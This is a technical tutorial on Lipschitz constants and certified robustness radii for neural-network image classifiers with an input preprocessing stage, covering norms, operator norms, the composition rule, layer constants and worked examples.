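# Lipschitz bounds for neural networks with an input preprocessing stage

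## Lipschitz constants, operator norms and adversarial perturbations

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If two inputs lie a distance d apart, a function with Lipschitz constant L gives outputs at most L × d apart. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust neural networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace this inequality to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. In machine learning, the constant measures how sensitive a neural network is to changes in its input. If an image classifier has a small constant, slight changes to an image cannot change its scores much. Researchers can use this limit to calculate a radius around the image within which no alteration changes the predicted class.

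The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is very hard to compute, so it is usually replaced by an upper bound, the product of the constants of the network's stages. Many classifiers also preprocess the image first, for example by rescaling, blurring or compressing it. A bound for the whole system must also include the constant of this preprocessing step in the product.

### Classifiers and input transforms

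A classifier takes a vector x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a vector of scores, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A feed-forward network computes the scores layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With this activation, the first layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). Training sets the entries of each layer's W and b.

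An input transform T, either fixed or learned, may map the raw image x to T(x) before the network f processes it. The complete system then computes f(T(x)).

A classifier's predicted label jumps from one class to another where the input crosses a decision boundary, and, as Brau and colleagues point out, a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant. The scores can have one, so "Lipschitz classifier" refers to the classifier's score function.

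### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the resulting inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change r that would make a network assign the image x + r to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel in its permitted range from 0 to 1. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the solution with a numerical optimiser. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

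Testing with random noise does not reliably reveal this weakness. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the predictions stayed correct. A test with noise, or with any finite list of attacks, therefore cannot rule out that an untried change of the same size would succeed. A guarantee has to cover every perturbation up to a stated size, which requires a definition of size.

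A norm supplies one. It assigns each vector a length, and it has three properties: the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its length by |a|, and only the zero vector has length zero. Work on adversarial perturbations mostly uses these norms of a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on:

- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …
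- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)
- ℓ∞, the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

On an image of four pixels, compare a change to two of them with a change spread evenly over all four:

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.4, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but the even change has a larger ℓ1 norm and a smaller ℓ∞ norm. A guarantee that no perturbation with norm below 0.3 alters the prediction would cover the even change if the norm were ℓ∞, but neither change if it were ℓ2. The gap between the norms widens with the number of pixels changed. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4.

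### The Lipschitz constant, global and local

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L, or equivalently the supremum of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. Any larger L also satisfies the inequality, and many authors call it "a" Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant depends on the norms chosen for the input and output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), follows the common convention of using ℓ2 for both unless stated otherwise. A function with a constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz and never increases distances.

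The global Lipschitz constant covers every pair of points in the input space. A local constant covers only pairs inside a stated region, usually a small ball around one input, so it cannot exceed the global one. Definitions of the local constant vary slightly. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one of the two points at a nominal input and varies only the other. The resulting constant can be smaller, and it is enough for a claim about the nominal input alone.

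Four functions of one variable show what the condition permits and what it excludes.

| Function | Continuous? | Local constant near 0 | Global constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | yes | 1 | 1 |
| x² | yes | 2r on the interval from −r to r | none |
| √x, for x ≥ 0 | yes | none | none |
| step: 0 for x < 0, 1 for x ≥ 0 | no | none | none |

A Lipschitz function need not be differentiable. For example, the absolute value and ReLU both have Lipschitz constant 1, but neither has a derivative at 0, where its graph has a corner.

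The squaring function satisfies |x² − y²| = |x + y| × |x − y|. It has no global Lipschitz constant because |x + y| is unbounded over the real line. But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so |x + y| is at most 2, and a transform that squares each pixel has Lipschitz constant 2 on images.

The square root has no finite Lipschitz constant on any interval that includes 0, however short. Between 0 and a small number h, the ratio of output change to input change is √h / h = 1/√h, which is 10 for h = 0.01 and 1,000 for h = 0.000001. On the interval from 0.01 to 1, the constant is 5. The square root is still continuous at 0, because the output change shrinks to zero as h does, only more slowly. Across the jump of the step function, the output change stays at 1 however close the inputs are, so the ratio for inputs a distance h apart is 1/h.

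The step function also has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so estimating its sensitivity from slopes at randomly chosen points would wrongly suggest that the function is constant.

### Operator norms

For a matrix A, the operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A lengthens any vector, that is, the largest value of ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero v. It is also the Lipschitz constant of the map x ↦ Ax + b. The bias b cancels in the difference between two outputs, (Ax + b) − (Ay + b) = A(x − y), so the ratio in the Lipschitz definition is ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖ with v = x − y.

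Take the 2 × 2 matrix A with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). It maps (1, 1) to (4, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, −2). Every vector in the plane is a combination v = s(1, 1) + t(1, −1), and A maps it to (4s, −2t). The squared lengths are

‖v‖² = 2s² + 2t² and ‖Av‖² = 16s² + 4t².

The second is at most 8 times the first, with equality when t = 0. So ‖A‖ = √8, about 2.83, and A stretches the difference between two inputs by exactly this factor when they differ along the diagonal (1, 1). Changing one coordinate at a time would miss this, because A maps (1, 0) to (2, −1) and (0, 1) to (2, 1), stretching each by only √5, about 2.24.

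A maps the unit circle to an ellipse whose semi-axes have lengths 2.83 and 1.41. These lengths are the singular values of A. When input and output are both measured in Euclidean length, the operator norm equals the largest singular value and is called the spectral norm. Other norms give different values for the same matrix. In ℓ∞, the vector (1, 1) has length 1 and its image (4, 0) has length 4. No input with entries between −1 and 1 has a longer image, so the operator norm is 4. For matrices of realistic size, finding these values takes an algorithm.

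### Gradients, Jacobians and ReLU networks

For a differentiable function with one output, the gradient gives the steepest local rate of change. Luo and colleagues state that on a convex domain, the function's Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the gradient's norm. A domain is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Without convexity, the equality can fail. For example, suppose a function is defined only between 0 and 1, where it equals 0, and between 2 and 3, where it equals 1. Its gradient is zero throughout, but for inputs just below 1 and just above 2, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is close to 1, so the Lipschitz constant is not zero.

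For a function with several outputs, the Jacobian replaces the gradient. The Jacobian is the matrix of all partial derivatives, the linear map that best approximates the function near a point, and its size is measured by its operator norm. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended the equality to functions that have several outputs and may have corners, for any choice of norms. They state it for any open region, but the example with the gap shows that the region should also be convex, as a ball is.

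A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece a fixed set of ReLUs is active, the others output zero, and the Jacobian is constant. For example, consider the matrix A from above followed by ReLU. Near the input (1, 3), both entries of Ax are positive and the local Lipschitz constant is 2.83. Near (−3, −1), the first entry is negative, so only the row (−1, 1) contributes and the constant drops to 1.41. Near (−1, −3), both entries are negative, so the output stays at zero and the constant is 0. The global constant is the largest of these values, 2.83, and cannot be higher because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.

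The network has no ordinary Jacobian at the borders between pieces, so Clarke's generalised Jacobian takes its place there. It consists of the limits of the Jacobians at nearby differentiable points and all weighted averages of those limits. The norm of a weighted average never exceeds the largest norm among the matrices being averaged, so the algorithm for exact Lipschitz constants in *LipBaB* (2021) can leave the border points out of its search.

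Software can compute the wrong slope where the input to a ReLU is 0. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch takes the derivative of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. They prove that such errors affect only a measure-zero set of networks, so they almost surely do not occur in a network whose weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

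### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

An upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true value, and a lower bound is guaranteed to be no larger. An estimate may be too high or too low. A bound is called sound if it can never fall below the true constant.

Certifying a prediction requires a sound upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is the margin (the highest score minus the second highest) divided by this bound, up to a factor that depends on the norm. Overestimating the constant gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still correct, while underestimating it gives a radius that may contain adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small upper bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist.

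Unsound estimates based on sampling can be far from the true Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants for small networks that distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 7, and for others that they trained on synthetic data. The largest gradient norm at randomly chosen points, a valid lower bound, was 42% below the true constant on the digits and 33% below it on the synthetic data. CLEVER, which fits a statistical distribution to sampled gradient norms, gave estimates that were 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data. A constant that is 37% too low inflates the radius by about 59%.

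More samples would not make such an estimate safe. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a counterexample from a staircase function with steep, narrow ramps in place of jumps. If each ramp takes up a millionth of its step's width, the slope on the ramps is a million. But 1,000 random points would all land on the flat sections about 99.9% of the time, and the function would look constant.

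Computing the exact value, which would avoid the choice, is NP-hard for networks in general, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the network. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, not even a good approximation can be computed in polynomial time for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Their exact method took 69 seconds on average for the digit networks, which have three hidden layers of 20 units each. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that the exact global ℓ2 constant is intractable even for the simplest input-convex networks, a restricted class whose output is a convex function of the input. According to *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), one can expect only guaranteed upper bounds for networks that are not very small.

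### Measuring from the raw input

An attacker changes the raw image that the system accepts, so the Lipschitz inequality must measure distances between raw images, before the transform T is applied. Suppose T standardises each pixel by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25, which multiplies distances between images by four. If an analysis of the network alone shows that no change below 0.4 in its input alters the prediction, the guarantee for the raw image is only 0.1, and quoting 0.4 as the system's radius would be unsound.

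A certificate for the whole system needs a transform constant L_T, a Lipschitz constant of the transform T from raw input to transformed input. Some transforms have no such constant. Bit-depth reduction, for example, rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, so two nearly identical images can end up a whole level apart. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) describes it as a staircase in front of the network. Researchers have nonetheless proposed input transforms as defences. Brau and colleagues count them among the methods that looked effective against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned attacks weakened them.

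## Deriving the bound from its parts

A bound that starts at the raw input relies on the fact that, when functions are applied in sequence, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole chain.

### The composition rule

Let g and h be functions with Lipschitz constants L_g and L_h, and apply g first. For any inputs x and y,

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(y))‖ ≤ L_h ‖g(x) − g(y)‖

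≤ L_h L_g ‖x − y‖.

The first line is the Lipschitz inequality for h at g(x) and g(y), and the second is the inequality for g at x and y. Luo and colleagues state the rule for bounded functions, but neither inequality requires boundedness, so the rule also applies to a layer Wx + b, which is unbounded.

The Lipschitz constant of h only has to hold on the range of g. If the outputs of g are bounded, h can therefore be the squaring function, even though squaring has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line.

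### The bound for the whole system

Let F be a network whose layers have weight matrices W₁ to W_k, and let T be the input transform. Two raw inputs x and x′ pass through the same stages, and each stage multiplies the distance between them by a limited factor:

1. The transform: ‖T(x) − T(x′)‖ ≤ L_T ‖x − x′‖.
2. The weights and bias of a layer: the bias cancels, so the distance grows by a factor of at most ‖W‖.
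3. The activation: if ρ is 1-Lipschitz, then |ρ(a) − ρ(a′)| ≤ |a − a′| for every entry. No entry of the difference grows, so its norm does not grow either.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 for every layer gives the product bound:

‖F(T(x)) − F(T(x′))‖ ≤ L_T · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

The biases still influence the true sensitivity, since they help to determine which ReLUs are active near an input, but the product ignores this.

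Szegedy and colleagues introduced the layer-by-layer product in 2013 and computed its factors for AlexNet, an image classifier. According to Brau and colleagues, the large values offered a first explanation of how two nearly identical images can receive very different scores.

### Constants of the other layers

Activations with a constant other than 1 add a factor of their own. Luo and colleagues list these values, with ℓ2 as the norm for softmax:

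| Activation | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU and ELU, with parameter α ≥ 0 | the larger of 1 and α |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| Swish | about 1.1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |

GELU and Swish are smooth relatives of ReLU whose slope rises slightly above 1 for some positive inputs. Twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 1.13¹² ≈ 4.3, and a bound that omits this factor is not sound. Sigmoid has a constant of 1/4. Some earlier work gave it as 1, which is safe but loosens the bound by a factor of 4 for every sigmoid layer.

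Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output using a mean and variance collected during training. These are fixed after training, so the operation is a diagonal matrix plus a bias. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give its Lipschitz constant as the largest value of |γ| / √(σ² + ε) over the channels, where γ is a learned scale, σ² the variance and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. A channel with γ = 1 and a variance of 0.01 is scaled by a factor of almost 10. When batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, the two form a single linear map whose norm is at most the product of their separate norms.

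Pooling layers replace each window of pixels with its maximum or its average. In the ℓ2 norm, the maximum has Lipschitz constant 1 and the average of n pixels has constant 1/√n. If windows overlap so that a pixel can belong to m of them, Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply the constant by √m. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, a pixel can belong to four windows, so the bound for maximum pooling is √4 = 2. The layer reaches this bound when one pixel is the largest in all four of its windows, because raising that pixel by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1 each, an ℓ2 change of 0.2.

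Many networks also have branches. If two branches with constants L₁ and L₂ receive the same input, adding their outputs gives a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, and concatenating them gives at most √(L₁² + L₂²) in ℓ2. A residual block, which computes x + h(x), therefore has the bound 1 + L_h. Luo and colleagues extend this to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products for all paths. Ten residual blocks in a row, each with L_h = 1, have 2¹⁰ paths and a bound of 1,024. One remedy is to replace the sum with a weighted average, αh(x) + (1 − α)x with α between 0 and 1, which is 1-Lipschitz whenever h is.

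The method fails for standard dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformer models. The sensitivity of self-attention grows with the size of its input, so it has no global Lipschitz constant to put into the product. Luo and colleagues give several bounds that hold inside a ball of stated radius.

### Matching the norms

In the proof of the composition rule, the distance ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ is both the output distance of g and the input distance of h. The inequalities for g and h can be chained only if both use the same norm for this distance.

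Suppose the transform is the identity, which has constant 1 in ℓ∞, and the network behind it is the single row of weights (1, 1), which has spectral norm √2. The product of the two constants is about 1.41. But raising both entries of the input by 0.1 is an ℓ∞ change of 0.1, and it raises the output by 0.2, so the true factor is 2. The product is too small because the two constants use different norms, and any radius computed from it is too large.

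One way to repair the chain is to use the operator norm of the weights for ℓ∞ inputs, which for a single row is the sum of the absolute weights, here 2. The other is to convert between norms using ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n ‖v‖∞, which holds for any vector with n entries. Here n is 2, so the conversion multiplies the constant by √2 and again gives 2. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the conversion factor is 28. The norm may change from stage to stage, as long as each stage's input norm matches the previous stage's output norm.

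### From the bound to a certified radius

Let L be a sound bound for the whole system in ℓ2, let c be the predicted class and let j be any other class. A perturbation δ of the raw input changes the score vector by some vector Δ, and the lead of class c over class j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j. The size of this change satisfies

|Δ_c − Δ_j| ≤ |Δ_c| + |Δ_j| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_c² + Δ_j²) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖₂.

The second step holds because (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) for any two numbers, and the third because Δ may have further entries. At the start, class c leads every other class by at least the margin. No class can catch up with it as long as

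‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this certificate. The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. At exactly the certified radius, the two scores could tie.

The scores here are the values before any final softmax. Softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the certificate can leave it out. The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues point out, so a confidently wrong prediction also has a large radius.

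For a general ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues replace √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, because Hölder's inequality gives |Δ_c| + |Δ_j| ≤ 2^(1/q) ‖Δ‖_p.

| Norm for inputs and scores | q | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ∞ | margin / L |
| ℓ2 | 2 | margin / (√2 L) |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | margin / (2L) |

L also differs from row to row, so the table does not show that ℓ1 gives the largest radius. If the inputs and scores are measured in different norms, the factor depends on the norm used for the scores.

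Some classifiers produce a single score s and choose between two classes by comparing it with a threshold t. The decision can change only if the score crosses t, and a perturbation δ moves the score by at most L‖δ‖. The certified radius is therefore |s − t| / L.

Treating the difference between two class scores as a single score also improves the certificate when there are several classes. Suppose the last layer is linear, with one row of weights w_j for each class, and let L_sub be a Lipschitz bound for everything before it. The lead of class c over class j then has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_sub ‖w_c − w_j‖₂. Tsuzuku and colleagues divide each lead by this bound and take the smallest result as the radius. This radius is never smaller than the one from the √2 formula, because ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last weight matrix, and it can be much larger if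 the rows are similar. For the rows (3, 0) and (3, 1), the difference has length 1, whereas √2 times the spectral norm is about 6.1.

Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use a local constant for each score difference instead of a global one. They find the largest gradient of the difference within a ball of radius R around the input, then divide the lead by that value. For perturbations in ℓp, they measure the gradient in the ℓq norm from the table. The certified radius is the smaller of this quotient and R, because the local constant does not apply outside the ball.

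For example, suppose a lead of 1 can fall at a rate of at most 1 within a distance of 0.5, and at a rate of up to 10 farther out. The quotient is 1, but the lead could reach zero at a distance of 0.55, so the ball certifies only 0.5. A larger ball raises the cap but may also contain larger gradients, so Hein and Andriushchenko search for the best radius R. For linear classifiers, the gradient is the same everywhere, and their formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

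### Certificates with an explicit front end

Few published certificates show the input transform as a separate factor. One that does appears in work on testing verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's prediction is stable. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct networks whose robustness they can prove by hand, so that they know the right answer in advance. In one construction, a front-end map P comes before D convolutional blocks. The front end has ℓ∞ constant L_front, and each block has ℓ∞ constant at most λ < 1. By the composition rule, the resulting features Φ(x) satisfy

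‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖∞ ≤ L_front · λᴰ · ‖x − x′‖∞.

At the nominal input, the correct class has score Γ and every other class has score zero. The correct class's score depends on the features through a weight vector w, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower it by at most ‖w‖₁ · L_front · λᴰ · ε. The bound uses the ℓ1 norm of w because that is the operator norm when features are measured in ℓ∞. The prediction is robust if Γ exceeds this bound.

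With L_front = 4, λ = 0.8, D = 10, ‖w‖₁ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.215. Omitting the front end's factor would give 0.054, and a network with Γ = 0.1 would be labeled "robust" without proof. The blocks in these networks are designed to shrink distances, which ordinary training does not make them do. The product bound can therefore be small even when the front end expands distances.

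A second form of certificate starts from a radius that someone has already computed in the transformed space. Suppose the prediction stays the same for every point closer than R_z to T(x). If ‖x − x′‖ < R_z / L_T, then

‖T(x) − T(x′)‖ ≤ L_T ‖x − x′‖ < R_z,

so T(x′) lies inside the safe ball and receives the same label. The radius for the raw input is therefore R_z / L_T. For the pixel standardisation in the previous section, this rule turns 0.4 into 0.1. If L_T holds only within a distance r of x, the radius is the smaller of r and R_z / L_T.

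This rule asks nothing of the network beyond the radius R_z, so the network need not have a useful Lipschitz constant. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, combine the rule with randomised smoothing. That method adds Gaussian noise many times, takes a majority vote over the resulting labels, and derives a radius from how clear the majority is:

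R_z = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. If the transform had Lipschitz constant 4, the radius for the raw image would be 0.64/4 = 0.16.

Zeng and colleagues split a network into an encoder and a classifier and add the noise between them, so only the classifier has to run for every noisy sample. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average time to certify an image from about 12 seconds to about 8. Their theorem as printed assigns the constant L to the classifier, but their proof uses the encoder's constant, as the rule requires. They build the encoder from layers with constant 1, so the radius certified at the encoder's output also holds for the image. The noisy votes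 only estimate p_A and p_B, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, also carry a radius back through a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor, but obtain it without random noise. They smooth the classifier with polynomials and use a numerical solver to look for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The step back to the image is sound, but the radius is too large, and therefore unsound, if the solver stops at a boundary point that is not the nearest. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that their radii are less accurate far from the boundary.

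### Why rescaling the input gains nothing

Shrinking the transformed input does not increase the certified radius if the network still computes the same scores, even though the radius is inversely proportional to L_T. Dividing every transformed value by 10 divides L_T by 10, but the first layer's weights must then be 10 times larger to produce the same scores, which multiplies ‖W₁‖ by 10. The product and the margin therefore stay the same, and so does the radius.

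Dividing all values by 10 also divides the radius in the transformed space, R_z, by 10, but leaves R_z / L_T unchanged. Zeng and colleagues use the same argument in reverse to show that allowing a larger constant cannot improve the certificate, since an encoder with constant L is equivalent to multiplying the input by L and then applying a 1-Lipschitz encoder.

If the first layer keeps its old weights, the shrunken input produces different scores. The product bound is then ten times smaller, but the margins usually shrink too. In a simpler case of this tradeoff, multiplying all the final scores by a constant changes the margin and L by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

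Changing the units of the raw image changes the numerical value of the certified radius but not the guarantee. A radius of 0.5 for pixels between 0 and 1 is the same as a radius of 127.5 for pixels between 0 and 255, so certificates are comparable only when they use the same scale.

### A worked example

Consider a system with two inputs and one score. Its transform is

T(x) = (tanh(2x₁), x₂/2).

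The first entry changes at most twice as fast as x₁, and the second changes half as fast as x₂. Each output entry depends on its own input alone, so L_T is the larger of the two factors, 2. The network behind the transform has the weight matrix W₁ = diag(0.5, 3), which multiplies the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 3. A ReLU follows, and then W₂ = (1, 1) adds the two entries. There are no biases. In ℓ2 the weight norms are 3 and √2, so the product bound is

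L = 2 · 3 · 1 · √2 ≈ 8.49.

At the input (0, 1), the transform gives (0, 0.5), the first layer gives (0, 1.5), and the score is 1.5. This is 0.9 above the decision threshold of 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.9 / 8.49 ≈ 0.106. The R_z / L_T rule gives the same radius. The network alone has the bound 3√2 ≈ 4.24, which certifies a radius of R_z = 0.9 / 4.24 ≈ 0.212 around T(x), and dividing by L_T = 2 gives 0.106.

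The table follows two perturbations of length 0.1 through the system and compares the distance after each stage with the limit from the product.

| After stage | Constant | Limit on the distance | x₁ raised by 0.1 | x₂ lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | – | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| T | 2 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.050 |
| W₁ | 3 | 0.600 | 0.099 | 0.150 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.600 | 0.099 | 0.150 |
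| W₂ | √2 | 0.849 | 0.099 | 0.150 |

Both perturbations are inside the certified radius. They change the score by 0.099 and 0.150, far less than the limit of 0.849, and the system's true Lipschitz constant is well below 8.49.

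## Input transforms with a finite constant

The product bound for a whole system includes L_T, which for a linear transform is the operator norm of its matrix. For a function applied to each pixel separately, L_T is the function's steepest slope over the range of pixel values. Preprocessing usually chains several such steps, and the product of their constants is an upper bound on L_T for the whole chain.

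### Standardisation with fixed statistics

Fixed standardisation subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation σ, both computed once from training images. Like batch normalisation with frozen statistics, it multiplies the input by a diagonal matrix and adds a bias. The diagonal entries are 1/σ, so the Lipschitz constant L_T is 1/σ_min in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation of any channel.

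PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation for its pretrained image classifiers, specifies pixel values between 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the three channels. The Lipschitz constant of the standardisation is therefore 1/0.224 ≈ 4.5, and a certified radius of 0.5 in standardised units guarantees a radius of only 0.112 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Because the three deviations differ by about 2%, the constant is almost exact for every channel. With deviations of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, it would be 20, which overstates the effect of a change in the second or third channel fivefold. Merging the division into the first weight matrix before computing its norm can remove some of this overestimate.

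An attack or certificate can also start from a perturbation budget in raw pixels and convert it to standardised units. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) does this for classifiers of financial-data images, and also converts the limits for valid pixels. With ImageNet's first channel (mean 0.485), for example, the valid range from 0 to 1 becomes −2.12 to 2.25. The paper computes its standard deviations from up to 512 training images, with a floor of 10⁻⁶ to prevent division by zero. A channel that hardly varies in training could still receive a Lipschitz constant of a million.

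### Resizing and filtering

Suppose a transform shrinks an image by replacing each block of s × s pixels with its average. This is average pooling without overlap, and its ℓ2 constant of 1/s follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the square of an average of s² changes is at most the sum of their squares divided by s². A change that is uniform within each block attains it. In ℓ∞ the constant is 1, because raising every pixel by 0.1 raises every average by 0.1. Two other ways of resizing behave differently:

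| Transform | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each s × s block | 1/s² | 1/s | 1 |
| Keep one pixel of each block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy each pixel s × s times | s² | s | 1 |

Keeping one pixel per block discards most of the image, but an attacker can put the whole perturbation on the pixels that remain, so its Euclidean length may not shrink. Copying each pixel into an s × s block repeats a change to that pixel s² times, which multiplies the change's Euclidean length by s.

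If a classifier for small images has an ℓ2 radius of 0.4, putting 2 × 2 averaging in front of it gives a radius of 0.8 for the full image. The larger radius does not allow a larger change per pixel, and an ℓ∞ radius stays the same. To change one average by 0.1, an attacker must change its four pixels by 0.1 on average, and the same change per pixel, over four times as many pixels, has twice the ℓ2 length.

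Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual steps can give a loose bound, depending on the order of the steps. Copying pixels has constant s and averaging each block has constant 1/s. Copying followed by averaging returns the original input, so the product of 1 is exact. Copying followed by keeping one pixel per block also returns the original input, but keeping one pixel has constant 1, so the product is s, which is too large by a factor of s.

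Filters that slide over the image use each pixel several times. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) splits a convolution into a step that copies each window's pixels into a column and a step that multiplies the columns by the filter weights. With k × k windows, a pixel appears in at most k² columns, so the copying step has an ℓ2 constant of at most k. For a 3 × 3 averaging filter, the weight vector has length 1/3, so the bound for the whole convolution is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

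For other filters, counting copies can give a loose bound. A common sharpening filter has weight 5 at the centre and −1 at the four nearest neighbours. Its weight vector has ℓ2 norm √29, so counting copies gives 3√29 ≈ 16.2. The sum of the absolute weights gives a bound of 9, which is valid in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ when the image is padded with zeros. A checkerboard pattern comes close to this bound in ℓ2, so sharpening can reduce a certified radius to a ninth of its original size.

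Interpolation computes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels. The weights for each output sum to 1, so the ℓ∞ constant is 1. The ℓ2 constant is at most the square root of the product of the interpolation matrix's largest absolute row sum and largest absolute column sum. Bilinear interpolation that doubles an image's width and height has row sums of 1 and column sums of 4, so its ℓ2 constant is at most 2. These constants hold only if the software does not round the resized pixels, because rounding has no finite constant.

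### Functions applied to each pixel

As with activations, the steepest slope of a function applied to every pixel separately is a valid constant in every ℓp norm.

Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 has slope 1 inside the range and 0 outside, so its constant is 1. Soft thresholding, which denoising methods use to suppress small values, sets values between −λ and λ to zero and moves all others towards zero by λ. Its slope is also 0 or 1 and its graph has no jump, so its constant is also 1. Hard thresholding, which sets small values to zero and leaves the others unchanged, has no finite constant because its graph jumps at the threshold.

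Functions that compress bright values usually expand differences between dark ones:

| Function | Slope at black (0) | Slope at mid-grey (0.5) | Slope at white (1) | Constant on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(2x) | 2 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 2 |
| log(x + 0.01) | 100 | 1.96 | 0.99 | 100 |
| √(x + 0.01) | 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5 |

The slope of log(x + ε) is 1/(x + ε), so its Lipschitz constant on non-negative pixels is 1/ε. A smaller ε brings out detail in the shadows but reduces the certified radius in proportion to ε. The offset in √(x + 0.01) makes its constant finite, because the plain square root has an infinite slope at 0. If an attacker could submit pixels outside the permitted range, clipping them before the logarithm or root would keep these constants valid without increasing the product of Lipschitz constants.

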